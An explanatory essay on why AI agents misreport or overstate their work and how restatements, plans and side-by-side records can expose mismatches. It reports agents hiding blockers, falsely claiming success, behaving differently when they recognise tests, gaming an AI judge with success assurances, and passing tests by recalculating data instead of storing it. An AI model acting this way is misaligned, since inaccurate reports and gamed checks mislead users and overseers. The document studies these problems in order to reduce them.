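OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

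Such a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the shop keeps household addresses in a separate file, and the agent can't find it. The agent compares email addresses instead and reports only that it removed 40 duplicate rows. The number is correct, but the owner also needed to know about the missing file.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models, has a section on "Blocker Deception". The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already included tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves with a broken search tool. Anthropic tests for similar problems. Smyth and colleagues note that its system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

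Each company chooses its own tests, so these results don't show whose models report most honestly. They may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it would at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

### Why agents overstate their work

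An agent may give a false report because it misjudged the state of the work, because it habitually ends its reports on a confident note, or because its training rewarded it for appearing to finish.

Misjudgement is most plausible where the agent can't easily see the result. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated robot from camera images and stated at the end whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the harness. Across these three set-ups, agents claimed success in 27 of 99 failed attempts but reported failure in only 2 of 126 successful ones. Random misreadings would have produced a more even split. But a near miss can look like a success on camera, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the agents were biased towards claiming success.

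Missing information can't explain the overclaims in OverclaimBench, because each agent's own log showed which files it had opened, though the agent may still have lost track of them. The effect of the Codex instructions is better evidence that agents can notice obstacles they don't report, because an agent that mentions an obstacle once instructed to could probably have noticed it before. However, the instructions may also have made the agent check more carefully.

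There is some evidence that claiming success can be a habit. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview falsely claimed success, its written reasoning was unusually long, and Advani found that the model produced arguments that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The software around a model can also create this habit. Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The same models sometimes recorded "fail" under the other two designs.

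The evidence that training rewards cause misleading reports is mostly indirect. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that admits a gap, but they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but nobody can tell whether the change helped without a version trained the old way for comparison.

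Yang and colleagues cite a clearer case from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to predict the output of tools. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. A model can therefore learn from rewards to overstate success, but this case doesn't show that the agents in the other studies learned to do so that way.

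The evidence can sometimes rule out missing information as the cause, but it can't separate habit from reward, because a reward may have created the habit. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the closing message and the other with a grader that compares the message with the records. Microsoft tried part of this by training Qwen3.8-27B with a reward based mainly on the final records. The number of ThinkingBox tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but those figures measure task success and don't show whether the agent became more honest about its failures.

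## Why users and tests miss the mismatch

A misleading report would matter less if users had another reliable way to find out that the result was wrong. They can compare the result with what the agent understood, test it, look through the error log or review the work by hand, but each of these checks can fail.

### No written interpretation to compare

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. Smith had given his AI agent a photo of a shopping list, Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in a cart that, according to the agent, Smith checked out himself. When he asked why, it replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on the list, the agent said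 it must have added them for no reason.

Before he paid, Smith could check the cart against his request, but he couldn't see how the agent had read his list. If the agent had typed out the list before shopping, eggs on it would have pointed to a misreading of the photo, and their absence would have meant that the agent added them later. The agent later gave two explanations, but they don't settle the question because the second replaced the first.

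Watching an agent work doesn't necessarily reveal how it interpreted the request. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate web pages. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, but 13 participants said they still had to infer the intent behind its choices.

### Tests that share the misreading

Coding agents often test their own work by running it on sample data and comparing the output with an expected answer. If the agent also chooses that answer, it may rely on the same interpretation that produced the work. In the customer-list example, the agent could count the repeated email addresses left in its file. If it used the same case-sensitive comparison it had used to remove rows, it would find none, and the test would pass. A test that ignored capitalization would find the six rows the agent missed, but no test for repeated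 email addresses can find the other 69.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's faulty code influences its tests. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for standard exercises, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. The models then wrote tests, either in a conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models caught about 25% of the faults in new conversations and about 14% when the conversation contained the faulty code.

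Once a model could see the code, adding the task description improved its results by only 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that models mostly wrote tests to fit the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their tests afterwards produced more tests but didn't close the gap. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar influence. When models saw buggy code, 3.84% of their tests confirmed the buggy behaviour and only 2.98% exposed it.

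Writing the tests in a new conversation prevents the code from influencing them, but the model can still misread an unclear request. If it starts again from "remove the duplicate customers", it may well identify duplicates by email address a second time. It can also misread the request in a new way. Of 100 invalid AI-written tests examined in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), 28 expected behaviour that the specification had not asked for, and 15 came from misunderstanding the description.

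Even a sound test reveals little about a condition the user left out. For *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed conditions from the descriptions of 49 programming exercises and checked for those conditions with hidden tests. They kept one visible test per exercise, which a program written from the shortened description alone could pass. One description asks for the unique elements of a list without mentioning that they should be in ascending order. The list in the visible test is already in that order, so a program that never sorts can pass.

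Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test in 94.3% of attempts, and GPT-4.1 in 92.7%. But averaged across the exercises, 54.5% of Sonnet's passing programs and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one hidden condition. These rates depend on what Haing and colleagues chose to remove, and nobody could have guessed some of the conditions. In one exercise, the program has to swap capital and small letters, and the hidden condition is that it must reverse text that contains no letters.

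On more than 90% of the exercises, either all of a model's passing programs broke a hidden condition or none did. A user who ran the agent several times to look for disagreement would therefore often find none, because the agent would make the same wrong assumption each time.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain why a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable. Their team at UC Berkeley, which includes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, describes software development as a loop in which an agent revises a program P until

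E(P, R, M) = pass.

Here R is the written requirements, M is the assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run, and E is the evaluator, such as a set of tests. R stands in for I, what the people responsible for the program want, and M stands in for W, the real world. The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I, and the *model gap* is the difference between M and W. "Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.

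The main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. An agent told to speed one up made it about six times faster. The new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could recalculate each one when it was requested.

The requirement gap was that the specification didn't say the store had to keep the values users supplied. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to write this down. The model gap was that the test values were predictable, while real users save values no program can predict. Closing one gap would have left the other open.

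When the user's own words serve as the requirements, the requirement gap is the expression gap. When the agent expands those words into detailed requirements, the requirement gap also includes the interpretation gap. The model gap can hide a fault even when the user and the agent agree on the task. For example, if the agent tests its work on 50 customers whose email addresses are all lowercase, the test passes, and a fault in handling capital letters appears only in the full list.

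Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, where E accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under conditions M already covers, usually because the tests don't try every case. A formal proof can close this gap, but it takes R and M as given and can't show that either is right. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes researchers who compared a written proof about the equations of fluid motion with the version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In one place, the Lean version used a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the intended statement.

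Extra reviewers have the same limitation if they work from the same documents. Krentsel and colleagues expect additional AI reviewers to catch ordinary defects, but not to supply new evidence about what people want or how the world differs from the assumptions. They argue this from the structure of the loop and don't test it. If an automatic judge misreads the request as the agent did, it could approve the 960-row file.

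### Clean logs

An error log records technical failures, such as a crash, a refused login or a missing file. An agent can misread a request without causing any of these. In the customer-list example, the agent opens the file, removes 40 rows and saves it, and every step succeeds. An order for 72 eggs is also valid. Most of the failed ThinkingBox attempts ended without an explicit error.

Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports that, in transcripts of real use, nearly one in seven sessions that looked successful in the logs had failed the user. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, and it published the figure without a sample size or a full account of how it judged failure. The figure also includes sessions that were too slow, too wordy or too difficult to verify, so the share in which the agent did something other than what the user wanted could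 be much smaller.

### What people catch when they review

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the built-in checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

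They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They had also checked something in most of the other tasks. The table shows how many tasks reached each stage on the main route to a fix.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the built-in checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
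| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. They most often missed defects when they relied on general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

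Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 16.7%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The 39% rate is specific to these defects, since it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had a written list of requirements to check against, which many users of agents don't have. But the requirements weren't their own, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Someone checking a mailing they had to pay for might take more care.

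In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's output. In one example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. The AI-written assertion looks reasonable but ignores pairs of equal numbers, which have a distance of zero.

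Participants correctly judged 74% of the valid assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident about both. This weakens the case for reading an agent's tests instead of its work, because users may not notice when a test checks the wrong thing.

People miss errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a research paper, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. So low detection rates for errors in AI work don't show that people are unusually careless with AI. But an agent can work faster than a colleague, which leaves the user with more to review.

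### Time pressure, fluency and past success

Careful review takes time. Salesforce says manually reviewing one agent session takes 30 minutes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time went into the repair. In separate interviews with 12 regular AI users, people said they checked less when in a hurry. The experiment didn't vary time pressure, so the interviews are the main evidence on it here.

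Users save time by relying on signs that the work is probably fine. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who struggled to review an agent's code sometimes treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants relied on the built-in checks and the test cases in the same way: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, checked this and found a fault.

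A fluent explanation can increase confidence without improving judgement. Kaufman and Murali showed some participants a plain-language comment beside each assertion, but overall the comments didn't make them more accurate. Participants judged less accurately with comments that described the assertion badly than with good ones, yet those who saw the bad comments were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). An agent's closing message could have a similar effect, although Kaufman and Murali didn't test one.

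Past success also leads people to check less. One interviewee said they examined a system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and left it alone. The experiment offers some support for this. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. But those 11 cases came from six people, and across all task orders, participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

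Showing people their mistakes may help for longer. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second round. Their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what they found, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Designers can also interrupt users with questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. People first asked to identify the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people asked to imagine changing one of its steps. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between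 participants ranked the assumptions group lowest for accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence that such questions help.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, so they could miss something the agent had passed over.

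### Whether an unnoticed mismatch matters

Some of these misses may not matter. Users could be sensibly saving their attention for important work, and several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked more when the stakes were high. A mismatch that nobody ever notices may also be harmless. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a program can pass its tests with a fault that never causes trouble because the conditions that trigger it never arise. For example, the customer-list agent's problem with capital letters would be harmless in an all-lowercase list.

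Users may not notice the failures that matter most. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Users tended to expect the more severe kinds to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match). They rated bypassing a security control among the most severe. Only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure from memory before they saw examples, so asking users what has gone wrong will also miss many failures.

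These ratings are opinions about short scenarios, and people may have judged some failures severe because the failures were hidden. Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible. That seems to support doubts about the ratings, but users can report only the failures they noticed. A user who didn't notice their agent bypassing a security control would have answered that it had never happened to them.

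Users can also notice the mismatch too late. Smith noticed the eggs once they were at his house, and the shop owner might learn about the surplus letters when customers complain. In other cases, the mismatch harms someone who never saw the request, such as a customer whose details the agent posted online.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to work out when skipping a check is reasonable. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. In his model, checking pays only when the agent's error rate is higher than

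κ / (c − R).

If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%, so the user should check an agent that makes a mistake in 2% of jobs. If a missed error loses the user only 30 minutes (c = 30), the threshold rises to 25%, and the user can reasonably skip the check.

In the model, the user knows the error rate. With the first set of values and a true error rate above about 8.5%, a user who believes an agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per job, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are included. In the programming studies, people missed errors while feeling confident, which suggests that people often don't know how far to trust the work in front of them.

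The formula also shows that skipping a check can make sense even when an error would be harmful. If finding an error took 60 minutes instead of 5, the first threshold would rise from 0.85% to about 10%. A user whose agent made a mistake in 8% of jobs would then do best not to check, even though each missed error wasted ten hours. The shop owner is in a similar position, because surplus households are slow to find by eye in a file of 960 rows. A line stating that the agent had treated "duplicate" as a repeated email address would take seconds to check.

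## Asking, restating and planning before work starts

A line stating how the agent interprets "duplicate" is most useful before the agent changes anything, because the owner can then correct a misreading in one reply. The agent can produce such a line in several ways, and the table shows how five of them could look in the customer-list example.

| Method | What the agent could write | What the owner has to do |
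|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Do you want one row per email address or one per household? | Choose |
| Restatement | You want each email address to appear only once. | Confirm or correct |
| Stated assumption | I'm treating rows with the same email address as duplicates. | Object, or do nothing |
| Plan for approval | I'll compare email addresses, delete 40 rows and save the other 960 for the mailing. | Approve or edit |
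| Sample case | These two customers share a postal address but not an email address. Should I keep both rows? | Accept or reject the outcome |

An agent asks a clarifying question only if it has noticed that the request has more than one reading, but it can restate the request without noticing this. An agent that has never thought of households can still write "each email address", and the owner can see at once that this is wrong. A plan works the same way, and an owner who knows roughly how many households there are has a second chance to notice the problem when they see the number 960.

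Stating an assumption requires the least effort from the user, but if the user doesn't reply, the agent can't tell whether they agreed or never read the message. This approach therefore works best when the user can still undo the work.

### Acknowledging a request and showing that it was understood

Clark and Brennan's account of grounding distinguishes acknowledging a request from giving evidence of understanding it. Long and Chilton apply this distinction to a user at Columbia University in New York who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area for a conference in Alexandria, Virginia. A reply of "Sure, I'll find you one" would only acknowledge the request.

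In Long and Chilton's version, the agent suggests a flight from LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and asks whether that would work. It explains that LaGuardia is closer to Columbia than the other New York airports are, and that Reagan National is closer to Alexandria than Dulles is. The user answers that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent then changes its rule for choosing airports and asks the user to confirm the new one.

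Long and Chilton point out that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. For example, a user may not think about whether a shorter trip to the airport matters to them until the agent proposes one. A restatement can therefore help users work out what they want, as well as check that the agent understood them.

This hypothetical example also shows a limit of restatements, which include only the choices the agent has foreseen. The agent's proposal covers price, time and airports but not payment, so approval of the LaGuardia flight wouldn't have stopped an agent from switching to the traveller's personal card partway through, as in Long and Chilton's other booking example. When a new choice comes up during the work, the agent has to ask again.

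A confirmation should also make clear which tasks it covers. If the agent saves the $100 rule, it may apply the rule to a later trip when the user cares more about a short journey to the airport. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to keep the rule for future trips, or say plainly that it applies only to this booking.

### Read-back in medicine and aviation

Some professions require people to restate the messages they receive. A pilot repeats an air traffic controller's clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. Hospital laboratories use the same procedure when they telephone urgent results. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), the people who took such calls repeated the message, which exposed errors in 29 of 822 calls, or 3.5%. This figure covers only the errors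 that repetition exposed, so it doesn't show what share of all errors the procedure catches.

Read-back is only a loose comparison for agents, because it mainly catches mishearing. An agent receives a typed request exactly as written, and it could repeat "remove the duplicate customers" perfectly while planning to treat customers who share an email address as duplicates. Teach-back, in which a patient explains a doctor's instructions in their own words, is a closer parallel. An agent's restatement likewise has to replace the ambiguous word with something more specific to be useful.

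### When a question is worth its cost

By the rule (1 − p) × L > q, an agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess times its cost exceeds the cost of the question. Dividing by L gives a threshold for doubt:

1 − p > q / L.

Suppose a question takes one minute of the shop owner's time. If the agent edits a copy of the list and guesses wrong, restarting it takes the owner four minutes. If it posts the letters and guesses wrong, the postage, printing and apologies are equivalent to 300 minutes of work. In both cases, the agent estimates a 10% chance that it is wrong.

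| | Editing a copy | Posting the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong guess (L) | 4 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Expected loss from guessing | 0.4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of asking (q) | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Ask if the chance of error exceeds | 25% | 0.33% |

The agent should therefore edit the copy without asking, but ask before it posts anything.

A wrong guess in the first column wastes little time only if the owner finds out soon enough. If the agent hands over the copy as finished work and the owner sends it straight to the printer, the wrong guess wastes 300 minutes. The agent can reduce that risk by stating its assumption when it delivers the copy, which adds only a few seconds of reading.

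A question may not prevent the error, since the owner may misunderstand it or answer vaguely. If it prevents the error with probability r, the condition becomes (1 − p) × r × L > q. With r at 0.5, both thresholds double, to 50% and 0.67%. The agent should still ask before posting, so even a question that works only half the time can be worth asking when an action is hard to undo.

Asking can also delay the work. An agent that stops to ask at the start of a job, while the owner is in a meeting, may get nothing done until the meeting ends. It could instead edit the copy, prepare the letters and ask just before the print run, so that only the last step has to wait. This makes sense when the preparation is easy to repeat.

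To justify posting without asking, an agent would have to be at least 99.67% sure that it had understood the request, and few agents could estimate their own accuracy that precisely. For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer for the agent to always restate what it is about to do than to decide whether to check based on its own confidence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

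Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject "naive instruction-following" and ask Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

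Under the constitution, Claude should also ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If it notices other bugs while fixing the one the user mentioned, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. One is a model that follows instructions only literally and so fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, and the other is a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants and so substitutes its own judgement for the user's.

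OpenAI wants the model to raise concerns and leave the decision to the user. For example, GPT can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should also cover every reading of an ambiguous request where possible, ask for clarification when needed, and not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

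OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also limits how freely an agent should interpret a request. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, so an agent shouldn't reinterpret a shop owner's request to serve some larger purpose of its own choosing.

Earlier versions are more explicit about assumptions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists the instruction "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and notes that it is a guideline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a guideline as an instruction that context can override even if the user doesn't explicitly cancel it. An agent might therefore infer from a user's hurried tone that it needn't state its assumptions, although hurried users may be the most likely to have left something out.

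The 2025 version also gives an example of a misunderstood task, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wanted the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's goals and ask when appropriate. This is close to the rule (1 − p) × L > q, since acting on a wrong assumption does serious harm if the assistant deletes the files but little if it sorts them into folders.

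In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which only OpenAI can change, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

The two companies agree on the main points, that a model should look past the literal words and shouldn't decide for the user. They differ in how they try to achieve this. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as an appeal to character and virtue. Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept that rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. That would support a fixed rule for the print run.

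Neither company specifies how unclear a request must be before the model asks for clarification. Both rely on the model to recognise that "duplicate" is ambiguous, which an agent fails to do when it guesses without noticing. The documents also describe how the models are meant to behave, which may differ from what they do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude.

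### Asking first and then summarising

Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, built an early system that both questions the user and restates the request. They wanted to prevent what they called "fake success", in which an agent seems to complete a task but delivers something far from what the user wanted. They put a separate model between the user and the agent that does the work. This model passes clear requests on unchanged, but when a request is vague, it asks the user questions and writes a clearer version for the agent.

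Researchers trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 played the user and another the assistant. In one of these, the user asks for the best yoga class in "my city". The assistant asks where the user lives and then what "best" means, suggesting possible answers each time. The user chooses San Francisco and five stars, and also asks for hot yoga, which neither question had mentioned. The assistant then sums up the request as a 5-star hot yoga class in San Francisco.

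The trained model, Mistral-Interact, correctly judged whether a task was vague in over 85% of cases. However, 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have been right 88% of the time, although it would also have bothered every user whose request was already clear.

Mistral-Interact recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, and its summaries included over 96% of the intentions that users had expressed. A summary can therefore record almost everything the user said and still lack an important condition that nobody raised. The user may not notice the omission, because everything in the summary is correct.

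Qian and colleagues also found that the agent doing the work set fewer unnecessary goals and used its tools less often after this exchange. This is evidence of efficiency, but weaker evidence that users got what they wanted, since an agent can also reach the wrong result in fewer steps.

### Letting the user judge sample cases

A user who struggles to describe a rule may still recognise a wrong result. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and university collaborators, uses that ability to find out what a program should do. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, as well as tests that each pair an input with an expected output. The user accepts or rejects one test at a time, and the system discards the programs that conflict with each answer.

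A test case is useful only if the possible readings of the request lead to different results. On the customer list, asking about two identical rows wouldn't help the agent, because one of them would be removed under any reasonable reading. Asking about two people at the same address with different emails would help more, because both rows stay if duplicates are matched by email, but they are merged if duplicates are matched by household. At best, each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining readings, so five answers could distinguish 32 readings.

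Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used it were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly and reported less mental effort. In a larger test with four models and two sets of Python exercises, the share of correct first answers rose by an average of 45.97 percentage points within five interactions.

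The larger figure is an upper estimate of what users would gain, because an idealised stand-in for the user answered the questions. Real users make mistakes; programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised faulty assertions only about half the time. A specific input and output may be easier to judge than a general assertion, but the study didn't compare the two.

The method also needs candidate programs that disagree, but as in the DevIntent exercises, a model may make the same wrong assumption every time. If every candidate matches customers by email address, no disagreement will prompt the system to show the owner two people from the same household. One remedy would be to ask the model for several different readings of the request before it writes any programs.

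### Approving a plan

A plan can expose a misreading that the user wouldn't have thought to ask about, but only if the user reads it critically. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during the work. But participants tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on reviewing AI plans, adding questions meant to make people think harder produced no clear improvement.

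Users may approve an agent's actions more automatically as they gain experience with it. Long and Chilton describe a traveller who, after several good bookings, checks only the agent's summary instead of the full itinerary, or lets the agent book any flight under $400 without asking. They don't count less checking as better alignment in itself. It is reasonable only if the agent is as reliable as the traveller believes.

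The way a plan is written can affect how likely someone is to approve it carelessly. Suppose the agent lists ten steps, starting with opening the file and making a backup, and mentions in step six that it will match rows by email address. The owner may approve the plan without reaching step six, the only one that matters here. The plan could instead begin with "I'll send one letter per email address, 960 in all" and leave out the steps that don't affect the result. The owner can compare that sentence with what they want without understanding how the agent will do the work.

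The owner is also more likely to pay attention to approval requests if they are rare. This is another reason for the agent to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, and to edit copies without asking. If the owner has to approve every harmless step, they may be clicking "yes" out of habit by the time the agent asks to print.

### Keeping the number of questions down

Questions irritate people, which is why each one used up some of the simulated user's patience in Drift-Bench++.

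The data from Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask fewer questions by asking only about the most important missing details. The vague tasks in their test set lacked an average of 3.68 details each, so an agent that asked about one detail at a time would need three or four exchanges before it started work. But the annotators gave the highest importance rating to only 65 of the missing details (18.57%) across 95 tasks, or about 0.7 per task.

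An agent could ask about the details at the highest level and state an assumption for the rest. In the yoga example, the city is at the highest level because no search is possible without it. "Best" is one level down, so the agent could assume it means highly rated and say so. The saving depends on the agent ranking the details as well as the human annotators did.

Qian and colleagues had their model suggest options with each question. This also saves effort, because the user can just pick one, and it may remind them of something they had left out. But the options may all share the agent's misreading. An agent that asked "Should I match on the main email address or the backup address?" would lead the owner away from households, unless it also offered "neither".

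### Acting on something other than the approved restatement

An agent can restate a request correctly and still not follow it, as the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* and the booking agents in *SEAM* did. A confirmation step would have falsely reassured their users.

Software can enforce precise conditions. If the traveller approves a limit of $400, the payment tool can refuse any higher charge, whatever the agent does. Replacing a vague term like "convenient", which software can't test, with a specific one like "lands at Reagan National" therefore makes the traveller's wish easier to enforce as well as to check.

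A saved copy of an approved restatement is useful even if the agent ignores it. If the owner approved "one row per household" but received 960 rows that didn't follow that rule, a misreading of the word "duplicate" is not a plausible explanation, and the search for the fault can start with what happened after the approval.

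## Recording the request, the interpretation and the result side by side

An approved restatement records only how the agent interpreted the request. To find out where a job went wrong, a reviewer also needs the user's original words and evidence of what the agent changed. A three-way record keeps the request, the interpretation and the result as separate entries and matches them item by item. A user could keep this record in a spreadsheet, though most existing tools keep only part of it.

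### What goes in each row

Each row covers one item, such as a condition the user set or a change the agent made, and has five fields.

| Field | What it holds | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | The user's exact words | Software copies them | When the user sends the message |
| Understood | What the agent takes those words to require | The agent | Before it changes anything |
| Assumption | Any choice the words left open, and how the agent settled it | The agent | Before the work, or when the choice comes up |
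| Delivered | What changed, with evidence | Software that reads the files or accounts | After the work |
| Verdict | A match, or the kind of mismatch | The user or another reviewer | Once before the work and again after it |

Software copies the user's words into the "asked" field because a paraphrase is already an interpretation. If the agent filled in the field, it could write "remove rows with repeated email addresses", and its interpretation would then match the recorded request whatever the user had written.

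Assumptions need their own field because many misreadings start with a gap in the request. Tang and colleagues found that the developer had left out something important in 44.10% of the episodes where a coding agent misread their intent. In one kind of case, the developer asked for pagination (separate pages to click through), and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

The "delivered" entry needs evidence from outside the agent. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a participant who told an agent to put a large latte in a shopping cart. The agent added a medium one but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. The error would appear in a copy of the cart but not in a record based on the agent's account.

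The agent has to write down its interpretation before it starts. If it waited until the task was done, it could describe whatever it did as what it had understood, and a reviewer would have no way to check. The agent that ordered 72 eggs gave two explanations afterwards, and neither was of much use. An early record also lets the user correct a misreading while it is still easy to fix.

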